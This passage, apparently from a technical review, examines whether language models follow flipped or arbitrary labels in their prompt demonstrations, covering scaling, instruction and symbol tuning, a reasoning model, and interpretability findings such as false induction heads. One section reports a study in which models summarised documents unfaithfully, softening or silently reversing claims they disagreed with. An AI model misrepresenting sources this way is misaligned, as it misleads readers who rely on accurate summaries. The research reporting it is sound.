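All three models choose the true label after random demonstrations, because random labels don't consistently contradict the prior. After flipped demonstrations, a model reverses its answer only if *d* exceeds *p*, which is true only of the large model. Like text-curie-001, the medium model learns the labels "foo" and "bar" but doesn't follow flipped labels. The small model can only guess when the labels are "foo" and "bar".

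The sum also shows why the conflict was hard to see in 2022. Min and colleagues mostly tested models with up to 13 billion parameters and 16 demonstrations, where *d* would have been small. But the sum ignores the fact that random labels rarely balance perfectly, and a model that learns readily from demonstrations will also pick up accidental patterns in them. This may be one reason why Kossen and colleagues found that random labels did more damage in larger models. The sum also doesn't explain why *d* should grow with model size.

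### The small models of 2024 and 2025

If only very large models could follow flipped labels, the small open models that many people now run on their own hardware would ignore them. Krishna Kumar tested eight such models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, and the paper claims that they cannot flip their labels. That claim rests on a "semantic override rate" that would be zero for any model, so the rate is not evidence either way.

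The accuracies are more useful. The table gives them for film reviews with eight demonstrations, together with the value of *f* that they imply.

| Model | Correct labels | Flipped labels | Implied *f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B, instruction-tuned | 84.2% | 66.9% | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 90.7% | 55.8% | 0.43 |
| Gemma-3-4B, instruction-tuned | 90.7% | 81.6% | 0.11 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 91.8% | 60.9% | 0.37 |
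| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 52.1% | 0.48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 91.9% | 37.4% | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 92.5% | 47.4% | 0.53 |
| Gemma-3-12B, instruction-tuned | 93.1% | 63.0% | 0.35 |

None of these models kept its normal accuracy. Most of the values of *f* could reflect either confusion or following the flipped labels, because the accuracies stayed near or above 50%. But the base version of Llama-3.1-8B must have followed the flipped labels on some reviews, because its accuracy fell clearly below chance. It was 83.4% with two flipped demonstrations, 66.4% with four and 37.4% with eight, so it was still falling quickly.

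Krishna Kumar found no sign that larger models in this range were better at following flipped labels, and the table shows no steady trend with size. Among the three Gemma models, the 4-billion-parameter one changed least. On hate speech, it fell only from 69.1% to 57.3%, while the smallest Gemma model fell most, from 73.0% to 35.9%. Size apparently mattered less here than differences between models and tasks.

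Demonstrations with flipped labels can improve accuracy compared with no demonstrations. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct correctly judged whether two questions were duplicates 40.6% of the time with no demonstrations, 71.6% with eight flipped ones and 78.4% with eight correct ones. This result is consistent with task recognition.

*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* covers seven models with about 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. When at most a quarter of the labels were correct, adding demonstrations lowered accuracy, although the small models of 2022 had hardly reacted to wrong labels. When the researchers flipped the labels and counted the flipped answer as correct, all seven models scored higher with demonstrations than without. The researchers concluded that all seven can learn a reversed relation from a prompt. That conclusion may be too strong. A model with a good prior will rarely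 give the flipped label without demonstrations, so demonstrations that merely confused it would also raise its score.

### Size or training

PaLM gives the cleanest evidence that size matters, because its three versions had the same training data and method and differed only in size. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) repeated the flipping test on Llama models with 3, 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, using five tasks with two labels each, 16 demonstrations, and 1,000 test prompts per dataset. As more labels were flipped, the small models' accuracy stayed flat and seldom fell below chance, while the large models' accuracy dropped steeply. This happened in both chat and base models, and on average the effect was at least as strong in the base models.

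Liu's finding that identical labels affect larger models more is weaker evidence for an effect of size. Liu measured the effect as the drop from normal accuracy. Almost every model fell close to 0%, so the model with the highest normal accuracy had the largest drop.

Comparing models from different years shows that training matters too. On the same dataset of film reviews, text-curie-001 gave the flipped label on about 20% of items and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 52.6%. OpenAI had not published the size of text-curie-001, but the GPT-3 model curie has about 6.7 billion parameters. If the two are the same size, the Llama model is only slightly larger.

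The differences between the prompts should have made the newer model follow flipped labels less. It saw 8 demonstrations, while the older one saw 32. Flipped labels seem to need many demonstrations, and *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* reports that a model needed substantially more to adopt flipped labels than to adopt a persona. Krishna Kumar's prompts also began with an instruction to classify the review as positive or negative, which points to the usual task. Wei and colleagues had found that the smallest Codex model got worse at learning "foo" and "bar" when the prompt used words such as "Review" and "Sentiment". The newer model still followed flipped labels more, which suggests a difference in training, but one pair of models on one dataset cannot show which part of the training was responsible.

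Even the 2023 results contain signs of this. The Codex models code-davinci-001 and code-davinci-002 share the name "davinci", which OpenAI otherwise used for a size class. Yet with "foo" and "bar" as labels, code-davinci-001 scored close to chance on two tasks where code-davinci-002 scored over 80%. If the two models are the same size, the improvement came from training. Wei and colleagues also gave models lists of numbers to sort into two groups according to a hidden formula. The largest Codex model could do this with lists of up to 64 numbers. All the PaLM models could do it with lists of up to eight, the longest they were given, and the model with 540 billion parameters did no better than the one with 8 billion. They concluded that size alone does not produce this ability.

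Wang and colleagues tracked recognition and learning during pre-training and found that the more the two abilities competed, the worse the model was at in-context learning. They also combined two small models to use both abilities, and the pair outperformed a model with more than twice as many parameters. Two models of the same size can therefore differ in how well they learn from a prompt, depending on how their training went.

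Within a family of similarly trained models, larger ones follow flipped labels more, at least when the sizes are far apart. But no single parameter count separates models that follow flipped labels from those that don't. With 32 flipped demonstrations per prompt, the accuracy of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 fell only to chance, while an 8-billion-parameter base model released in 2024 fell below chance on film reviews with eight.

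### A reasoning model, and the models of 2026

*Reasoning models* are language models trained to write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) ran the flipping test on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It used Wei and colleagues' method for film reviews, with 16 demonstrations per label, no instruction and 100 test items. It also measured the length of the reasoning in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

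| Labels flipped | Accuracy | Average length of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 407 tokens |
| 25% | 94% | 769 tokens |
| 50% | 74% | 1,542 tokens |
| 75% | 30% | 2,412 tokens |
| 100% | 6% | 1,184 tokens |

With every label flipped, *f* is 0.92/0.96, or about 0.96, so DeepSeek-R1 followed the flipped labels almost completely. It followed them more closely than text-davinci-002 did, but the older model's figure is an average over six tasks, several of them harder than classifying film reviews. The test did not include a version of DeepSeek-R1 without the reasoning training, so it cannot separate the effect of reasoning from the effects of size and other training.

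Flipping 50% of the labels makes them random, and this lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy by 24 points on a task that it could do almost perfectly. Min and colleagues had found average losses of under three points with random labels. A model that searches for a rule may find one even in random labels. In one chain of reasoning, with 75% of the labels flipped, DeepSeek-R1 considered whether the labels were simply reversed and rejected the idea because some did not fit. It then counted how often the letter "e" appeared in each review, and settled on "positive" for even numbers and "negative" for odd ones. Some of the errors at 75% therefore came from invented rules, not from following the flip. The reasoning was longest at that level, where most labels contradicted the model's prior but the rest ruled out a simple reversal. When every label was flipped, a simple reversal fitted all of them, and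 the chains were half as long.

No published test of this kind appears to cover a leading model of 2026, reasoning or otherwise. The closest evidence comes from Bodner, who tested OpenAI's gpt-6-luna and several commercial decision models with prompts that drew on a pool of labelled examples. Plausible wrong labels on 30% of the pool lowered every model's accuracy, and four of the six decision models other than Jev did worse with these examples than with none. The newer of two versions of Jev lost 3.7 points more than the older one on the same items.

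Bodner also compared deleting some of the examples given to Jev, which removed correct information, with giving them wrong labels, which also added false information. Deletion lowered performance by 13.1 points less than wrong labels did, so most of the damage from wrong labels came from the model acting on them. But the wrong labels were a minority and did not follow one fixed rule, so the experiment does not show whether a 2026 model would reverse its answers, as DeepSeek-R1 did, if every label in its prompt were flipped.

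## The effect of instruction tuning and of many examples

Flan-PaLM is PaLM trained further on about 1,800 tasks phrased as instructions, some with demonstrations in the prompt, so comparing the two models at the same size shows the effect of that training. Jerry Wei and colleagues ran their flipped-label test on both models at 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. When every label was flipped, PaLM's average accuracy over six tasks fell as low as 31%, while no version of Flan-PaLM fell below chance.

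The same training made the models better at learning labels with no meaning. When the labels were "foo" and "bar", Flan-PaLM-8B beat PaLM-8B by 9.6 points and nearly matched PaLM-62B. The benefit was greatest in the smallest model.

Instruction tuning can help with one test and hurt the other because only flipped labels have to overcome the prior. In the earlier sum of prior strength *p* and demonstration strength *d*, suppose PaLM has *p* = 2 and *d* = 3, and instruction tuning raises *p* to 5 and *d* to 4. The total for "foo" and "bar" is *d*, which rises from 3 to 4. The total for flipped labels is *p* − *d*, which rises from −1 to 1, so the model returns to the true label even though it has become better at learning from demonstrations.

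The training data make such a change plausible. Instruction tuning used ordinary label words, so every demonstration that taught the model to use the input-label pairs also confirmed what the words meant. The model had no practice in choosing between the pairs and the usual meanings when they conflicted. Jerry Wei and colleagues leave open whether the training gave Flan-PaLM stronger priors or made it rely more on those it had, since either would give the same result in the flipping test.

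Not all instruction-tuned models behave like Flan-PaLM. The InstructGPT model text-davinci-002 followed flipped labels on about 84% of items. Jerry Wei and colleagues did not compare it with GPT-3 because they could not tell whether the two differed only in instruction tuning. Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version allow a cleaner comparison. In Krishna Kumar's test on film reviews, the share of items on which the model followed the labels, *f*, was about 0.65 for the base model and 0.53 for the instruction-tuned version. The difference is in the same direction as in PaLM but much smaller, and it comes from one dataset.

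### Training on arbitrary labels

Flan-PaLM may have stopped following flipped labels because its training never separated labels from their usual meanings. If so, training that does separate them should reverse the effect. Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) tested this on Flan-PaLM in *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*. They took 22 classification datasets, removed the instructions, and replaced the labels with symbols from a pool of about 30,000 numbers, letter combinations and words. Each training prompt had 2 to 10 demonstrations per label and used its symbols consistently. One prompt might label favourable reviews "river" and another "4082", so the model had to learn what each symbol meant from the demonstrations. None of the training prompts had flipped labels.

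They then tested the models on six two-label tasks that were not in the training data, with four demonstrations per label, all with flipped labels. They also flipped the labels of the test items, so a high score means that the model followed the demonstrations, unlike in the PaLM comparison. As a control, they gave the same models an equal number of extra steps of ordinary instruction tuning.

| Flan-PaLM model | Original score | More instruction tuning | Symbol tuning | Implied *f*, original | Implied *f*, symbol tuning |
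|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 26.5% | 26.3% | 53.0% | 0.05 | 0.57 |
| 62B | 23.8% | 24.2% | 57.5% | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| 62B, longer pre-training | 27.3% | 26.5% | 62.3% | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| 540B | 20.7% | 19.2% | 54.7% | 0.08 | 0.56 |

The last two columns are rough estimates from applying the formula for *f* to these scores and to each model's average accuracy on the same six tasks with ordinary labels. By these estimates, the original models hardly followed the flipped labels at any size. The 540-billion-parameter model has the lowest original score mainly because it was the most accurate with ordinary labels.

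Symbol tuning raised the scores by 26 to 35 points, while extra instruction tuning raised them by almost nothing, so the content of the training made the difference. But the new averages are only a little above 50%, about what a model would get by guessing. Results on individual tasks are better evidence that the models followed the flipped labels. The symbol-tuned models scored well above chance at detecting complaints in tweets, judging whether a sentence is subjective, and spotting legal sentences that overrule an earlier decision. Wei, Hou and colleagues concluded that symbol tuning had only partly restored the ability to follow flipped labels. On average, the tuned models did this about as well as the original PaLM models or better.

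The kind of symbol used in training mattered. Flan-PaLM-8B scored 54.8% on flipped labels after training with words alone, but 33.3% with numbers and 34.3% with letter combinations. The 62-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. Numbers and letter combinations have little meaning to disregard, whereas labelling a review "river" trains the model to disregard a word's normal meaning, as it must when a bad review is labelled "positive".

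This training made the smallest model, Flan-PaLM-8B, worse on prompts with ordinary labels and an instruction, where its average accuracy over 11 tasks fell from 63.9% to 57.6%. It had apparently learned to treat all labels as arbitrary, even when their meaning would have helped. The larger models improved slightly on the same prompts. Mixing ordinary instruction data into the training is a possible remedy, but the models followed flipped labels less as the share of symbol data fell.

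### Assistants of 2025 and 2026

Later instruction tuning differs considerably from Flan-PaLM's, but it can also make models less responsive to demonstrations. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B on tasks where the answer depends on information found only in the demonstrations. In one task, the model sees one person's answers to some survey questions and has to predict their next answer. Across these tasks, instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. On eight ordinary tests of ability, also with demonstrations, it raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2.

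Accuracy understates the change. On answers to the World Values Survey, Gemma's accuracy fell only from 42.1% to 40.4% after instruction tuning, but its average loss rose from 1.50 to 4.10. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the right answer, so the instruction-tuned model gave some right answers extremely low probabilities. Sorensen and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning creates priors too strong for demonstrations to shift, or gives models too much practice on questions with a single right answer. They did not test flipped labels, which contradict the meanings of words in a way that a person's unusual opinions do not. Their remedy resembles symbol tuning because it trains a base model on prompts containing many examples whose outputs the model could not have guessed in advance. Models trained this way usually matched the base model's accuracy.

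Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, studied a different conflict between a prompt and a prior. They wrote 940 pairs of documents in the style of institutional reports. Within each pair, the documents are identical except that one makes a claim the model should agree with and the other makes the opposite claim. They asked 22 versions of models from eight families to summarise them, and a further model judged whether each summary reported the claim as written. Their measure is

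gap = share of faithful summaries of agreeable documents − share of faithful summaries of opposing documents.

A model that reports every source accurately has a gap of zero, even if it disagrees with half of them. With a plain request for a summary, the gaps ranged from 3.8 to 32.3 points, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest. Some summaries softened the claim or added a correction, and others stated the opposite of the source without noting the change. On political, moral and other questions where the models had no firm belief, the gap was close to zero.

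Much of the gap comes from training after the base stage. For the 70-billion-parameter Tulu-3 model, the gap was 4.2 points after training on example answers and 31.2 points after the next stage, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Zahraei and colleagues rebuilt the preference pairs for a model of their own so that the preferred answers were faithful summaries of opposing documents, and its gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. As with symbol tuning, changing what the training rewarded undid part of the effect. Telling models in the prompt to stick to the source was less reliable, and it made 5 of 15 models less faithful.

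Larger models had larger gaps. The gap was 7.2 points for Llama-3.1 8B and 26.1 points for Llama-3.1 70B. This reverses the trend for flipped labels, which larger models within a family follow more. The two results are compatible if size strengthens both the prior and the ability to learn from demonstrations. The documents test only the prior, because the prompts contain no demonstrations from which a model could learn to answer against it.

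For that reason, the study is weak evidence of how a 2026 assistant would treat mislabelled examples. In the most relevant version, the model had to choose one of three labels for whether the document supported a claim, so it could not hedge. Across 19 open models, the average gap was 33.0 points on safety and social topics, such as health misinformation, but 13.2 on plain facts and mathematics. A film review with a flipped label is more like the second group, since it gives an assistant no reason to protect the reader from a harmful claim.

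### From a few demonstrations to many

All of these comparisons used a fixed and fairly small number of demonstrations, or none, but models follow wrong labels more as the number of demonstrations grows. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one flipped demonstration lowered accuracy on sentiment by 5 to 10 points, and eight lowered it by more than 40. Researchers disagree about where this increase ends. Kossen and colleagues called the effect of the model's prior permanent.

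"Permanent" could mean two things. The prior might always leave some trace in the model's probabilities, or it might keep the model from ever following flipped labels reliably. The sum of *p* and *d* shows how far apart these are, if its totals are *log odds*, the logarithm of how many times more probable one label is than the other. Let *p* be 2 again:

| Strength of demonstrations | Probability of the demonstrated label, ordinary labels | Probability of the demonstrated label, flipped labels |
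|---|---|---|
| *d* = 3 | 99.3% | 73.1% |
| *d* = 6 | 99.97% | 98.2% |

In log odds, the two columns differ by 2*p*, or 4, in both rows. The prior has not weakened, but in the second row it almost never affects the answer. In practice, the prior's influence on answers depends on whether *d* keeps growing as the prompt gets longer. The plateau that Kossen and colleagues observed suggests that *d* stopped growing in their models, but those models could take only short prompts by later standards.

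Adding demonstrations can keep improving accuracy well beyond a few dozen examples, at least when their labels are correct. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) found that accuracy was still rising with thousands of demonstrations on many datasets with large numbers of labels. Such tasks require the model to learn more than a swap of two words, so the result shows only that a plateau at a few dozen examples need not be a general limit of in-context learning.

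*Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal et al., 2024) extended the study of demonstrations to hundreds of examples. Krishna Kumar cites it for the view that smaller models struggle to override the meanings of labels even with that many examples, but does so in one sentence and gives no figures. This second-hand claim is not enough evidence to decide whether the prior's effect is permanent, and it doesn't cover larger models.

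Combining demonstrations with fine-tuning is another way to make a model follow wrong labels. On the yes-or-no puzzle with swapped answers, *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* reports the best results for a model fine-tuned on prompts that contained demonstrations. With fewer than ten examples, a model fine-tuned without demonstrations scored higher, but only because it was close to guessing. The other models could already solve the puzzle but had not yet learned that the answers were swapped, so they reasoned correctly and gave the wrong word.

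The amount of data needed to override a model's prior should also depend on how strong that prior is. *A Systematic Comparison of In-Context Learning Strategies for Peptide Property Prediction* (2026) tested models on classifying peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. In 22 of 25 combinations of model and task, the models did worse with flipped labels than with no labelled examples. A language model presumably has much weaker expectations about a string of amino acids than about a film review, so false labels change its answers more easily. The result shows that the models used the labels, but not that they consistently reversed their answers.

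### Correct demonstrations against a wrong prior

In flipped-label tests, the prior is right about the input and the demonstrations contradict it. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies the opposite case, in which the prior is wrong and the demonstrations are correct. When vision-language models, which take images as well as text, are shown a picture of a peacock with three legs and asked to count them, they often answer "two" because peacocks normally have two legs.

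The researchers built 1,160 test images for five tasks: counting legs, naming an animal's colour, naming the shape of a road sign, judging which way an object faces, and judging where one object is relative to another. In 650 images the usual answer was correct. The researchers edited the other 510 to make the usual answer wrong, for example by turning a stop sign into a diamond. The models saw up to 32 demonstrations, each with its correct answer. The researchers balanced the answers and mixed normal and edited images where they could, so a model could not do better just by favouring a common answer or always rejecting the usual one.

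With 16 demonstrations, accuracy on the edited images rose by 27.2 points in the 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL and by 15.1 points in the 32-billion-parameter version. On the normal images, it rose by 2.9 points and fell by 1.6 points, respectively. This suggests that the demonstrations taught more than the format of the answer, since learning the format alone should have improved accuracy on both kinds of image. The versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters gained less, and their gains were less concentrated on the edited images.

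The demonstrations improved accuracy even when the prompt stated the prior outright. Without demonstrations, adding a sentence such as "Dogs typically have 4 legs" before the question lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's counting accuracy from 33.0% to 28.9%. With the sentence still in the prompt, sixteen demonstrations raised accuracy to 51.0%, a slightly larger gain than without the sentence. All the models in the study were instruction-tuned, so instruction tuning had not made their priors impossible to override.

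However, this is an easier test than flipped labels, because the picture itself supports the answer that the demonstrations encourage. The model only has to give the picture more weight than its expectations. When a film review's label is flipped, the text and the prior both favour the true label, and only the demonstrations favour the other one. Demonstrations also did not reliably give the models an ability they lacked. When the models had to count between 8 and 16 plain shapes, where no prior about animals could mislead them, demonstrations raised accuracy at some numbers and lowered it at others.

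In one control, Wang and colleagues gave the models wrong labels by shuffling the answers among 32 demonstrations. They used simple drawings of shapes, which gave the models no misleading expectations. The 2-billion-parameter model scored 63.4%, compared with 63.7% with no demonstrations, while the 235-billion-parameter model fell from 81.1% to 57.5%. Although the shuffled answers contained no rule to learn, the larger model lost almost as much accuracy as DeepSeek-R1 did when half the labels on its film reviews were flipped.

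## How wrong labels act inside a model

When a model gives a wrong label after demonstrations with wrong labels, it may have failed to work out the right one, or it may have worked it out and then replaced it. The final answer looks the same either way, so researchers have examined the calculations between the prompt and the answer, mostly in models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

### Reading the answer layer by layer

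A language model keeps a list of numbers for each word in the prompt, and a series of layers adds to those numbers. Each layer contains *attention heads*, which bring in information from earlier words, and a *feed-forward block*, which works on one word's numbers at a time. After the last layer, a final step turns the last word's numbers into a probability for every possible next word. The *logit lens* applies this final step early, for example after layer 10. It gives the answer the model would produce if the remaining layers added nothing.

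In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt used the logit lens on 11 models and 14 text classification datasets. In their main test, they replaced every label in the prompt with a wrong one by a fixed rule, which for two labels means swapping them. In the early layers, accuracy was about the same as with correct demonstrations. After what they call *critical layers*, accuracy kept rising with correct labels but fell with wrong ones. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the two accuracies diverged between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets.

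The experimenters call the later decline *overthinking* because switching off the late layers often made models do better on wrong demonstrations. The table shows averages over the 14 datasets for three models. The last column gives the share of the accuracy lost to wrong labels that the models regained.

| Model | Correct labels | Wrong labels | Wrong labels, late layers off | Share regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
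| GPT2-XL | 54.2% | 42.0% | 44.6% | 22% |
| GPT-J | 65.5% | 37.4% | 47.7% | 37% |
| GPT-NeoX | 61.7% | 45.2% | 46.1% | 5% |

GPT-J regained just over a third of its loss, and the gain in GPT-NeoX was smaller than the margin of error. Llama-2-7B fits the claim better, since stopping after layer 19 beat the full model on all 14 datasets. The pattern also depended on the wording of the prompt. Of 15 formats for film reviews, accuracy rose and then fell with ten but not with four others, and the remaining one worked badly even with correct labels.

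Halawi and colleagues conjecture that the model "knows" the right answer and "says" the wrong one. But when they replaced "positive" and "negative" with "A" and "B", the middle layers did no better than chance on the film reviews. The middle layers may therefore contain something narrower than the right answer, since the logit lens seems to pick up the model's prior association between a favourable review and the word "positive".

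### The heads that copy labels

Switching off only the late attention heads in GPT-J raised accuracy on wrong demonstrations to 47.6%, almost as much as switching off the late layers entirely. Switching off only the late feed-forward blocks left it at 38.0%. This suggested that wrong labels act through late heads that attend to the demonstrations.

Halawi and colleagues searched for such heads with a toy task in which the model sorts objects into plants, sports and animals. When the prompt labels "tomato", "garlic" and "kale" as "sport" and then asks about "beet", some late heads attend to the word "sport" after the other vegetables and make it more probable as the answer. Halawi and colleagues called these *false induction heads*, after the already named *induction heads*, which find an earlier match for the current text and copy what came next.

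They chose the five heads in GPT-J that did this most clearly on the toy task, about 1% of the total, and set their output to zero. On the 14 real datasets, this shrank the gap in accuracy between correct and wrong demonstrations by 38.9% on average, while accuracy with correct demonstrations fell by only 1.3 points. Removing five random heads hardly reduced the gap. Removing the chosen heads closed 31% of the gap when the labels were random instead of consistently wrong, and 15% when half the labels were wrong.

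The heads that copy wrong labels may be the same ones the model uses to learn from any demonstration. Gao and Gao traced how three base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters learn arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar". In the middle layers, about 20 heads copy the kind of sentence, for example "pleasant", to the position of the label after it. In the upper layers, about 90 heads compare the new sentence with these stored kinds and copy the labels that match. This procedure works the same way whether or not the labels are right. Removing GPT-J's copying heads did little harm when the labels were correct. If GPT-J works similarly, this is because its prior already gave the same answers, and removing the heads would presumably damage its ability to learn "foo" and "bar".

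Gao and Gao also measured the two quantities in the earlier sum, the strength of the prior *p* and of the demonstrations *d*, in log odds. They gave the models 12 demonstrations of tasks such as telling animals from food, once with the natural label words and once with the words swapped. The log odds in favour of the demonstrated label are *d* + *p* with natural labels and *d* − *p* with swapped labels, so half the sum of the two results is *d* and half the difference is *p*. In all three models, *d* was between 2.7 and 2.9 and *p* was between 2.2 and 2.7. The two therefore nearly cancelled when the labels were swapped, and the models were close to undecided.

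Their results also correct one assumption in the sum, that *d* is the same for "foo" and "bar" as for real label words. With arbitrary labels, the log odds were only about 1.7, roughly a third of the 4.9 to 5.4 that natural words gave. Natural words brought in additional copying heads, so they strengthened the demonstrations' effect as well as adding the prior.

Gao and Gao found that the words' ordinary meaning also influences the output largely in the late layers, where the copying heads have to outweigh it. This complicates the idea that the right answer comes first and the copied label later, because in these models the prior and the demonstrations seem to compete there.

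### Eight identical labels

Liu's experiment with identical labels is the clearest report of a wrong answer replacing a right one. The main task was to tell dogs from cats by short descriptions such as "barks, fetches sticks". All eight demonstrations had the label "cat", and all the test descriptions were of dogs. Four of the six base models got none right, and the best got 12%.

Liu applied the logit lens to Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers. Between layers 9 and 11, the model favoured "dog" over "cat" on nearly 100% of the test items. By layer 14, that share had fallen to 0%. Liu concludes that the middle layers encode the correct answer and the upper layers override it.

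Two features of the experiment weaken this conclusion. Every test item was a dog, so middle layers that favoured the word "dog" for any description would also have scored 100%. Ruling this out would require reading the same layers on descriptions of cats. Liu did run the reverse test, with "dog" as the only label and cats to classify, but the results given are for the final answers of Pythia models. The score also fell after layer 11 with balanced labels, from about 100% to 49%, so the late layers of this model lost half of the right answers even when the demonstrations did not favour the wrong label.

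Another problem is that four of the six models scored only 51% to 60% with balanced labels, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and their scores varied widely between runs. The tests were also small, with 10 items per class in the basic set-up and at most 100 items per model. Only Qwen3-8B was clearly good at the task, scoring 86% with balanced labels and 0% with identical ones. It was also the largest model tested, so the experiment does not show how larger models would behave.

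Part of the collapse is a uniform push towards the demonstrated word. *Contextual calibration* measures how strongly a prompt favours each label when the input has no content, such as "N/A", and discounts that preference. It raised Pythia-1B's accuracy with identical labels from 0% to 60%, about what the model scored with balanced labels and no correction. The model never achieved a perfect score, so comparing it with one doesn't support Liu's description of the missing 40 points as a remaining effect of the identical labels.

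### Transplanting part of a calculation

The logit lens shows what a layer favours, but not whether that layer causes the final answer. *Activation patching* tests for causes. The experimenter runs the model on two prompts that end in the same question, one with balanced labels and one with identical labels, and records the numbers inside the model during the first run. During the second run, the experimenter replaces the numbers at a chosen layer with the recorded ones and lets the model finish. If the answer changes back, the difference between the prompts acted through that layer. Liu measured the effect as

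recovery = (patched − identical) / (balanced − identical),

where each term is the probability of "dog".

In Pythia-1B, this probability was 0.443 after balanced labels and 0.048 after identical ones. Replacing the output of the attention heads at layers 7, 10 and 11 raised the lower figure to 0.431. These averages give a recovery of 97% (0.383/0.395), while Liu reports 98.4%, with a 95% confidence interval from 84% to 112%. The average recovery over all 560 sets of three layers was 18%, so these three layers matter far more than most. Replacing the output of only four of the model's 128 heads gave 88% recovery.

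The effect is spread across more layers in Llama-3.2-1B, where the best three layers gave a recovery of 42% and the best five gave 89%.

Restoring an answer by patching does not show that the model had it before. The patched activations come from a run in which the demonstrations included the label "dog", so they may supply information that the other run lacked. When Liu switched off the heads in Pythia-1B that seemed to promote "cat" most, instead of replacing their output, the probability of "dog" stayed near zero and accuracy with balanced labels fell. Other heads apparently took over the copying, and the removed heads had been helping the model answer correctly when labels were balanced.

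### Tasks without a prior

If the right answer in the middle layers comes from the model's prior, it should not appear first in a task where the model has no prior. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, tested such tasks on Qwen3 and Llama-3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In one task, an unfamiliar symbol stands for an arithmetic operation, such as addition, which the model has to infer from the demonstrations. They made a single demonstration follow a different operation, such as multiplication.

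A single wrong demonstration lowered accuracy by an average of 16 points across the two tasks, and by as much as 58, even though correct demonstrations always outnumbered it. When Qwen3-4B then got an item wrong, its answer followed the wrong demonstration 81% of the time, so the demonstration had misled the model in a particular direction instead of simply confusing it.

Jiao and colleagues trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers for detecting a piece of information in a layer's numbers, and found signs of both operations in the early and middle layers. The logit lens gave neither operation much probability until the late layers, where both rose together. In the last layer shown, the correct operation had a probability of 0.39 and the wrong one 0.22. The model carried both possibilities forward until one came to dominate late, sometimes the wrong one, without the right answer appearing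 first.

Switching off a few attention heads that were sensitive to the wrong demonstration raised accuracy by up to 11% (relative) in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, but by less than 2% in Qwen3-4B. *When Context Misleads* (2026) also places part of the effect of misleading demonstrations near the end of the model it studied, with the main candidates in layers 33 to 35. The search covered only layers 24 to 35, so it could not have found candidates in earlier layers.

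### Demonstrations as evidence

These experiments describe parts of the machinery. A different kind of explanation asks what the whole model is computing. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the fact that each document in the training data tends to stick to one subject and form. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer from the text so far what kind of document it is. Given "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was", it infers a list of people and nationalities and continues with "Polish". Demonstrations are then evidence about which task the prompt contains, and the model weighs the answers that the possible tasks would give:

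P(answer) = sum over tasks of P(answer given the task) × P(task given the prompt).

In the film review example, suppose there are only two possible tasks, ordinary sentiment and reversed sentiment. Before any demonstrations, the ordinary task is 1,000 times as likely, and labellers make a mistake one time in ten. A flipped label has a probability of 0.1 under the ordinary task and 0.9 under the reversed one, so each flipped label multiplies the odds of the reversed task by 9. After *n* flipped labels, those odds are 9ⁿ/1,000.

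| Flipped demonstrations | Odds of the reversed task | Probability of the reversed task | Probability of "negative" for "I left the cinema smiling" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 2 | 0.081 | 7.5% | 16% |
| 4 | 6.6 | 87% | 79% |
| 10 | 3.5 million | over 99.99% | 90% |

Two wrong labels could easily be mistakes, but ten are very unlikely to all be mistakes, so they outweigh even a strong prior that the task uses correct labels. Each flipped label multiplies the odds that the task uses flipped labels by 9, and each correct label divides them by 9, so equal numbers of each leave the odds unchanged. This is consistent with the small effect of random labels on accuracy.

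Real models update more slowly than this. According to *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, each further demonstration adds less evidence than the one before, so the total from *N* demonstrations grows as *N*^(1−α), where α is fitted to the model's behaviour. If α were 0.5 in the example, evidence would grow with the square root of *N*, and the reversed task would become more likely after ten flipped labels instead of four. The plateau that Kossen and colleagues observed is harder to explain this way, because evidence that keeps growing, however slowly, should eventually outweigh any fixed prior.

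Xie and colleagues proved that, under strong assumptions, a model's predictions approach the best possible as the number of demonstrations grows. The model must have learned the distribution of its training text exactly, and the prompt's task must appear in that text and be easy enough to tell apart from the other tasks there. They also tested small models on artificial text built from five hidden patterns, and in-context learning worked for those patterns but failed for new ones. On this account, a model can follow flipped labels only if its training text contained something like reversal, which seems likely for a model trained on much of the internet.

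The theory gives no reason to expect larger models to behave differently, because it assumes every model has learned the training text perfectly. In the artificial-text experiments, a 16-layer model scored 85% and a 12-layer model scored 81%, although they predicted the training text equally well. The margins of error overlap, but Xie and colleagues found the same tendency more generally and did not explain it.

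### Why larger models might be more sensitive

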